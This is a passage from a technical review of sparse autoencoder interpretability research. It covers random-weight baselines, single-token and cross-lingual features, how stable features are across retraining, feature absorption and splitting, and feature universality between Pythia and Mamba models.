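- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no two occurrences of "the" looked alike

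For 100 features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of when the feature was active. It then used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of passages. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

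The trained and random models did differ in how many token types each feature responded to. The team measured this as the entropy of each feature's activation across token types in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token type has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, so most of the random models' features responded to one or a few token types even in deep layers.

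Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. The control's features had high entropy in every layer, but explanations of them were nearly useless. And a feature for "the" in mathematical prose has zero entropy, even though it depends on the context.

Random networks can have interpretable features because random arithmetic doesn't erase the structure of the input. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few hidden directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the numbers in z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

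Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an SAE may still find the sparse pattern. Every "the" also enters the network as the same vector, and each layer adds its output to what it received, so part of that vector is still there at the end. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random network may even make its input look sparser. They leave open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

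The one-layer transformer from the previous section gave an earlier hint of this. After shuffling its weights, the researchers still found many SAE features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the other features.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average interpretability score can't show that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem after randomising parts of the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on standard benchmarks.

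### An informal clustering baseline

Another control is k-means, which puts each activation in a single cluster and rebuilds it as the average of that cluster. This is close to a TopK SAE with k = 1. In an informal experiment from a forum post, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance in activations from Pythia 70M. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often passed 90%. One reader tried GPT-2 and got about 87% for k-means and 95% for an SAE with 32 active features. The experimenter corrected the post's figures after readers found mistakes, and took the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

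These clusters contain tokens in context, so unlike Brown clusters they could separate "the" in mathematics from "the" in a recipe. But k-means needs a separate cluster for every combination of word and subject. For 100 words and 50 subjects, that is 5,000 clusters, while an SAE with two active features per token could represent the same combinations with 150 features. Explained variance is a poor test of this advantage because the most common combinations dominate the average.

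### Whether models use single-token features

A feature that only detects a word may still matter to the model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for features of this kind. They count a feature as single-token if one whole word, with its variants, clearly dominates the feature's strongest activations. Only 364 features in GPT-2 Small met this definition, 91% of them in the first layer. Allowing word fragments raised the number to 4,227, so how common these features appear depends heavily on the definition.

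For the causal test, the team picked features whose directions lined up with the embedding of one particular token. They removed each feature's contribution from the activation and measured the change in the model's score for that token. They then compared the result with the effect of removing other features that were about equally active:

| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
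|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers, but it was often small. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, removing a feature lowered the token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. If the scores of other tokens stayed the same, these drops would cut the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. Removing features in early layers changed the output less but disturbed the following layers more, no doubt partly because more layers follow.

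The way the team chose the features may explain some of the effect. Removing a direction that lines up with a token's embedding will tend to lower that token's score, whatever the feature does. But when they compared the features with others that lined up with embeddings about equally well, the effect was still significant in eight of nine cases.

The last column of the table shows how often a token stayed within twice its previous rank, as read from the same layer. This almost always happened with Llama Scope, so other features must have carried much of the same information. Llama Scope covers different language models from the other two families, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. But Gemma Scope and BatchTopK features for the same tokens also differed in their effects on the same Gemma models. The difference reversed when the team changed only the activation function, so the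 team suspects that other parts of the training recipe caused the original difference. So even for a feature as simple as a word detector, a causal result from one SAE may not hold for another SAE of the same model.

### Features that depend on context

A feature can depend on the word, on the context or on both:

| Feature | "the" in a proof | "the" in a recipe | "prime" in a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
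| The word "the" | active | active | – |
| "The" in mathematics | active | – | – |
| Mathematics | active | – | active |

Brown clustering can represent only the first of these, while LDA can come close to the third with a mathematics topic. The feature for "the" in mathematics combines the word and the context, like the many features for "the" in the one-layer transformer. Such features help predict the next word because different nouns follow "the" in a proof than in a recipe.

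A word feature is easy to mistake for something more abstract. For example, a feature for the word "therefore" would look like a reasoning feature to anyone who only compared reasoning text with other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and data, 30% to 78% of them had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens.

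Changing the words while keeping the meaning is a better test. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, together with paraphrases. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the letters without changing the words. For each sentence, Karne recorded which features were active at the last token in Gemma 3 27B. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one:

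| What differs between the sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.73 |
| Wording | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

If each sentence has 22 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means about 12 are shared, and 0.13 means about 5. Most of these sentences presumably end with a full stop token. A clustering of word types would put all those full stops in the same class, whether or not the sentences were related, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 must come from the context. The results came in much the same order in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, though the overlaps in Llama were lower.

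In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), activating the same plural feature made a model predict plural verbs in different languages.

These features are still less general than their labels suggest. Karne took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject such as "diseases and conditions". At layer 16, these features were inactive on 15% of the English paraphrases and 21% of the Serbian versions. At layer 53, they were inactive on 7% of the English paraphrases and 30% of the Serbian versions, with 35% inactive for Serbian in Cyrillic and 26% for the same sentences in Latin letters. Cyrillic Serbian is rare on the web, so the features may work best on the forms of text that were most common in the training data.

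Faulty labels also explained some of the misses. Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand, and in 42% of them the sentence didn't contain the labelled concept. The feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason the label left out.

### Layer depth and model size

How much the languages share changes with depth, but not in the same way in every model. In Karne's test, the overlap for sentences that share only their meaning peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers and language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers.

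A decline near the end makes sense because the model has to produce words in a particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that changing a few language features in the final layers can switch the output language. It also reports shared representations in models whose training text had no dominant language, so these representations don't depend on translating everything into English.

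But *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the shared fraction rose steadily with depth in Qwen models and was already about 90% in Gemma. Its prompts were reasoning problems, and many of the most widely shared features marked the move from reasoning to an answer, so the kind of text may explain part of the disagreement. Entropy also rose with depth in the trained Pythia models, which is compatible with a late decline in sharing because a late feature can respond to many different words in one language.

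There is less evidence about model size. Anthropic reports that languages share more circuitry in larger models, and that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. Cho and colleagues found that the share of single-token features was 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Both results suggest that larger models have relatively more features that go beyond individual words, but each comes from comparing very few models.

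Dictionary size can have the opposite effect. Dooms and Wilhelm found that as a dictionary grows, each feature responds to fewer token types. Comparing a small model and dictionary with a large model and dictionary could therefore show little change, even if both effects are strong.

The length of the text also matters. In a preliminary study, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025, *Circuits Updates*) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences shared more features than the first. Unrelated sentences shared fewer features at the end of a paragraph than at the start. This is probably because the model has more context by the end, so a fair comparison between models needs passages of similar length.

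### Which claims need a word-identity baseline

Researchers who claim that a dictionary reveals what a model has learned need a word baseline, because a random network can get similar interpretability scores to a trained one. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence until the SAE reconstructs activations better than a table with one vector per token type. Researchers don't need a word baseline if they say only that a feature detects the word "the".

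Researchers can test a feature labelled "deception" by checking whether it stays inactive when the words that usually activate it appear in innocent text, and whether it activates when someone describes a deception in other words or another language. Karne's results suggest that the feature will often fail the second check in less common languages, even when the label is accurate for English.

Counts of features shared by two dictionaries need the baseline too. Any two models trained on English have to process "the", so word features could produce many matches even if the models had little else in common. Word features could also lower the count, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that many features that don't reappear after retraining respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

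## Which features recur when the dictionary is retrained or enlarged

Two SAEs trained on the same activations, with only the seed changed, learn noticeably different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two runs on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. Two runs on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42%. Johnson's hidden Markov models also depended on their random starting point, but Johnson compared only the scores of different runs, not their categories.

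The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them across SAEs. They computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once using the features' encoder weights and once using their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The similarities formed a high group and a low group, so a cut-off between the two is reasonable.

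Training more dictionaries with different seeds increased the share of features that had a partner, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight, and the trend suggests that some never would. Many of these features are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't 86.5% of the time. The feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A language model may therefore represent a concept even if one dictionary has no feature for it.

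### How often each feature comes back

Comparing two runs doesn't show whether a feature reappears nearly always or only half the time. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a team at T-Tech trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. For each feature in one reference run, the team counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

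Stable features matter more to the language model than unstable ones. The team removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. Even then, removing stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions. This is partly to be expected, because training only weakly favors a feature over the alternatives if it hardly affects the reconstruction error.

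Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its explanation alone in 88% of cases. However, some stable features detect single words.

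The team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some features still had accurate explanations, as Heap and colleagues found for other random models, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining the dictionary can therefore reveal a problem that does not show up in interpretability scores.

### Different arrows in the same plane

A feature that changes between runs may still reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose part of each activation can point in any direction in a plane. One run covers the plane with three features, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another covers it with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is 60° from the nearest one in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

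Yet both runs can reach every point on the sheet with at most two arrows. The first run's arrow at 0° is the sum of the second run's arrows at 60° and 300°, and the second run's arrow at 60° is the sum of the first run's arrows at 0° and 120°. If the activations point in all directions equally often, both dictionaries are equally good, and the seed determines which one training finds. The sheet is the same in both runs. The split between birds and fish in the co-occurrence table is fragile for much the same reason.

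The T-Tech team found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features effectively occupied 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also accounted well for the unstable sets in other runs, but even random subspaces of that size, about 450 to 500 dimensions, would overlap considerably. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions. It worked about as well on another run as on the run it was trained on, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7.

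An experiment with artificial data shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features. The team generated activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

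Pooling features from several runs can reduce the instability. The team collected the features from different runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that less stable directions can still help reconstruction.

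### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues looked for signs of stability within a single run in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on Pythia 70M at each of three sparsity levels, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256.

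With 256 features active at a time, 69% of the dictionary's features were never used, and only about 16% of those used often enough to study were stable. The activations of Pythia 70M have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is hardly sparse, and many different combinations of features can probably rebuild the same activation.

Lim and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict stability from six statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. They measured its accuracy as the chance that a random stable feature gets a higher score than a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using all six statistics gave 0.869, while using frequency alone gave 0.610.

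The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to allow more ways to rearrange the feature vectors. They suggest that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every training run to produce several features for them.

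Crowding could also have made false matches more likely, because any arrow in a crowded region is likely to have a close neighbor in another run. To check, the team compared when the matched features were active. With 64 active features, the activity of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Most matches were therefore the same features and not just nearby ones. This result concerns features that reappear, so it is compatible with the T-Tech team's explanation of those that don't.

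The classifier trained on Pythia 70M also worked on other models, with one important condition:

| Target model | Scaled for Pythia 70M | Rescaled for the target | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

The classifier expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from the mean. The effect on reconstruction error varies 142 times as widely in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M. Scaled with Pythia's mean and standard deviation, it outweighs the other five statistics and makes the predictions worse than guessing. Rescaling with the new model's own mean and standard deviation fixes most of this and requires only one run on that model. The method worked less well when the amount of training changed: a classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored at most 0.697 on the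 same SAEs after a billion. Lim and colleagues haven't tested it on other layers or types of SAE.

### Good reconstruction comes before stable features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the full version's after a small fraction of the data. The features took longer, as these results for Gemma 2 2B show:

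| SAE type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pairings agree | Also similar enough (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK sets the average number of active features per token over a batch, not the number for each token. The higher percentages can be misleading because paired features can have little in common. One pair with moderate similarity matched a feature for medical words such as "cancer" with one for mathematical expressions and code.

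Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had used different random seeds. If the runs did share a seed, changing it as well might lower the percentages further.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. The T-Tech team trained its SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features under certain conditions, including that training gets close to the best solution and that there is only one best solution, apart from the order of the features. The three arrows on the sheet of paper violate the second condition, so even unlimited data would not determine their angles.

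### Why the percentages differ

These studies report anything from 2% to 75%, partly because they count differently:

| Study | Model | Features | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
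| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder matches, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |

The figures of 52% and 75% for GPT-2 describe the same dictionaries. If a feature has an 80% chance of reappearing in any new run, it will pass a test against one other run 80% of the time and a test against two other runs 64% of the time. It will almost never reappear in at least 95% of 95 runs.

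The type of SAE and the sparsity also matter. The T-Tech team compared several versions on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

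ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK SAEs. In the published version of their paper, they suggest that TopK SAEs may be less stable because their features switch on and off abruptly, which could give training more places to get stuck.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia 160M, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features in common. When the T-Tech team enlarged dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. The low figure for Llama 3 8B comes from the largest dictionary in the comparison and a strict matching rule, so it isn't good evidence that larger language models have less stable features.

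All these teams except Ghosh and colleagues, who varied the amount of data, gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes matches easier to find. Retraining an SAE on fresh text might recover fewer of the original features.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary can replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless, since the two can be combined to find all tokens starting with either.

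Absorption is more of a problem. Unlike a broad class in Brown's merge tree, a broad feature can miss cases where a narrower feature is active instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responds to words starting with S but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

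Absorption happens because it makes the SAE sparser without making its reconstructions less accurate. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is a + b, and the activation for another word starting with S contains only a. With one feature for each direction, reconstructing "short" takes two active features with a value of 1 each, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second feature instead points along a + b, it can reconstruct "short" perfectly on its own with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The encoder only has to learn to switch off the "starts with S" feature when b is present.

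Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity could reduce absorption but did not eliminate it. A feature that seems to detect deception could therefore be inactive in some cases of deception because a narrower feature has absorbed them. Comparing decoder directions between dictionaries would not reveal this. In the example, the "starts with S" feature points along the direction a before and after absorption, so it would count as the same feature even though it no longer responds to "short".

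### The case against a canonical set of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further. They argue that SAEs fail the last two criteria. Researchers had once hoped that a large enough SAE would find the true features of a language model.

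"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by training eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserting features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Better reconstruction meant that the new feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while worse reconstruction meant that it duplicated information already there. Features with a similarity below about 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some features altogether.

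Other features in the larger dictionaries combined simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, and use only one at a time. This makes it sparser, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features from smaller SAEs trained directly on the language model's activations. The resemblance matters because an SAE will split almost any set of vectors into parts, so a plausible list alone would be weak evidence. Leask and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct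 dictionary size and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one fixed set of features could still underlie all these dictionaries. They assume that a model represents an input x as:

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

Each a is the direction of a basic feature, called an atom, and each z is that atom's strength in the input. At most K of the M strengths can be nonzero at once, and the directions must differ enough for the strengths to be recovered from f(x). Peng and colleagues prove that if the atoms occur in varied enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active features for some inputs.

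Their recovery principle concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. It guarantees that a dictionary with m features will approximately recover every atom i that satisfies:

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. The principle assumes that the dictionary allows K active features and comes close to the lowest possible reconstruction error. It also assumes that each of any two atoms sometimes occurs without the other, although a separate proof covers hierarchies.

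The number of features an SAE can use at once affects which features it learns. If it can use two, then six features, three for colours and three for shapes, are enough to rebuild all nine coloured shapes exactly, and separate features for the combinations would take up space that rarer features could use. If it can use only one, it needs a feature for each of the nine combinations. On this account, combinations like "blue square" appear because the SAE is too sparse.

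Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. The SAEs take their inputs from two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. One is from Google's Gemini family, and the other is Nemotron, which is based on Llama.

- Many features of a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of Gemini directions and 69.4% of Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when the features were active gave 59.7% and 66.4%.
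- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. The overlap was between 26% and 59%, even between Wikipedia-based texts and others. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which the data vary most, usually gave no matches and never more than 15%.
- A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and the narrower ones below them. For word beginnings, places and species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

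According to the third prediction, a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return. It did so for text that starts with the letter "a". The table shows how much of the text with each beginning activated the best "a" feature:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

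Peng and colleagues explain the dip at medium sizes with an example about pets. If a dictionary has room for only one feature for cats and dogs, it learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature responds to pets in general. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest one, the dip disappeared. Much of the splitting may come from too strict a limit on active features.

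### How far the argument reaches

Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting size and sparsity did not get rid of absorption, while Peng and colleagues expect broad features to return in large enough dictionaries. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how strongly features are active. In Chanin and colleagues' simplest example, every feature has a strength of 1, so "short" is a + b, where a is the direction for "starts with S" and b is the direction specific to "short", and one feature along a + b can replace two. Peng and colleagues assume that a narrow feature can be stronger than the broad one. If "short" is sometimes a + 2b, the feature along a + b needs a value of 2 and the "starts with S" feature needs a value of −1. SAEs don't allow negative values, so absorption no longer gives a perfect reconstruction. In a real model, though, the strength of "short"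 relative to "starts with S" may well be nearly constant, in which case absorption would still let the SAE use fewer features with little error.

The tests also used whole-text embeddings, while most interpretability research uses activations for single tokens, which depend heavily on the current word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

The theory also requires the right value of K, which nobody knows for a real model, although simulations suggest the value need not be exact. It assumes that the atoms sum exactly to the representation, whereas real SAEs always leave some error. Its guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. The 70% match rate is far better than this guarantee, so the proof doesn't explain most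 of the result.

The 70% also describes only the most easily found features. It amounts to about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and doesn't show whether the rest would reappear in another run. The theory implies that more common features should be more stable. Peng and colleagues found this when they compared dictionaries of different sizes, but in Lim and colleagues' experiments frequency was a poor predictor of which features reappeared when the seed changed, and for GPT-2 it predicted no better than chance.

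### Features that form a curve

The theory also assumes a finite list of directions, which fits poorly with curves such as the circle of months. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a curve or surface, called a manifold. It can use a small group of features that together span the space containing the curve, or it can divide the curve among features that each cover a short stretch.

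Tiling would make features less likely to recur. Retraining with a new seed could shift all the tiles along the circle, and enlarging the dictionary could split them into smaller ones without ever reaching a final set. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of tiles.

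Manifolds could also stop large dictionaries from finding rare features. If all features are simple directions, a new feature is best used to represent the most common concept still missing, much as the recovery principle says. But if a common manifold can always be tiled more finely, using new features to tile it may reduce the loss more than using them to represent rare concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million of the concepts in the data and used nearly all its other features on the manifold.

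Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra tiles. Activations in real models may vary this way too.

Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms, because ordinary features can trace a curve if they tend to be active together. They found small groups of features that did this for dates and colours. But a tiled curve would look much the same, so their finding doesn't decide between the two accounts.

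The angles between features are a better test of tiling, because features that divide a curve finely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. Lim and colleagues found hardly any near-duplicate features, but their dictionaries had only 8,192 features. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between features for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 features to 0.008 with 131,072, whereas tiling would have raised it. But word beginnings are separate categories, so the same measurement for months or years would be more informative.

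## What is shared across architectures and model sizes

A feature that appears every time researchers retrain a dictionary may still exist in only one language model. To learn whether language models generally share it, researchers have to look for it in models with different starting weights, sizes, architectures or training text.

The universality hypothesis is that similar features form across models and tasks, and so do similar circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it in *Zoom In* for networks that classify images. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four vision networks, but they called their evidence anecdotal. If the hypothesis is true in its strongest sense, researchers could build a kind of periodic table of features and use it for every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few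 important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also thought the truth might lie in between.

Researchers have since tested the hypothesis on language models in three main ways:

- They match individual features by how closely their activity agrees on the same text. A good match shows that two features respond to much the same inputs. It doesn't show that they are the same feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs would also be active together.
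- They calculate a similarity score for two whole sets of vectors. This can detect agreement spread over many features, but the score doesn't reveal which concepts the models share.
- They train one dictionary on several models at once. Each shared feature then needs only one label, but the training itself favours agreement.

### A transformer and a model without attention

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched features between two small models, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and instead carries information from token to token in a fixed-size state. Both models split text into tokens in the same way and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile.

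The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity had the highest correlation with it. For comparison, they repeated the search with a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, and with SAEs on another Pythia model that had a different seed:

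| What the Pythia features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture made little difference. Retraining only the SAE lowered the average correlation between matching features from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the language model as well lowered it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by only 0.02 more. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but almost no individual neurons had counterparts. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 6 usually had its match around layer 12 of Mamba.

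The search method made matches easier to find, though. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates there, compared with 295,000 in the other Pythia model. Several Pythia features could also share the same match. Under Paulo and Belrose's stricter one-to-one rule, fewer than half of the features matched even between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

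The closest matches, with correlations near 1, were the least surprising. They were mostly features that responded to single tokens, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark, and Heap and colleagues found such features even in random networks. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

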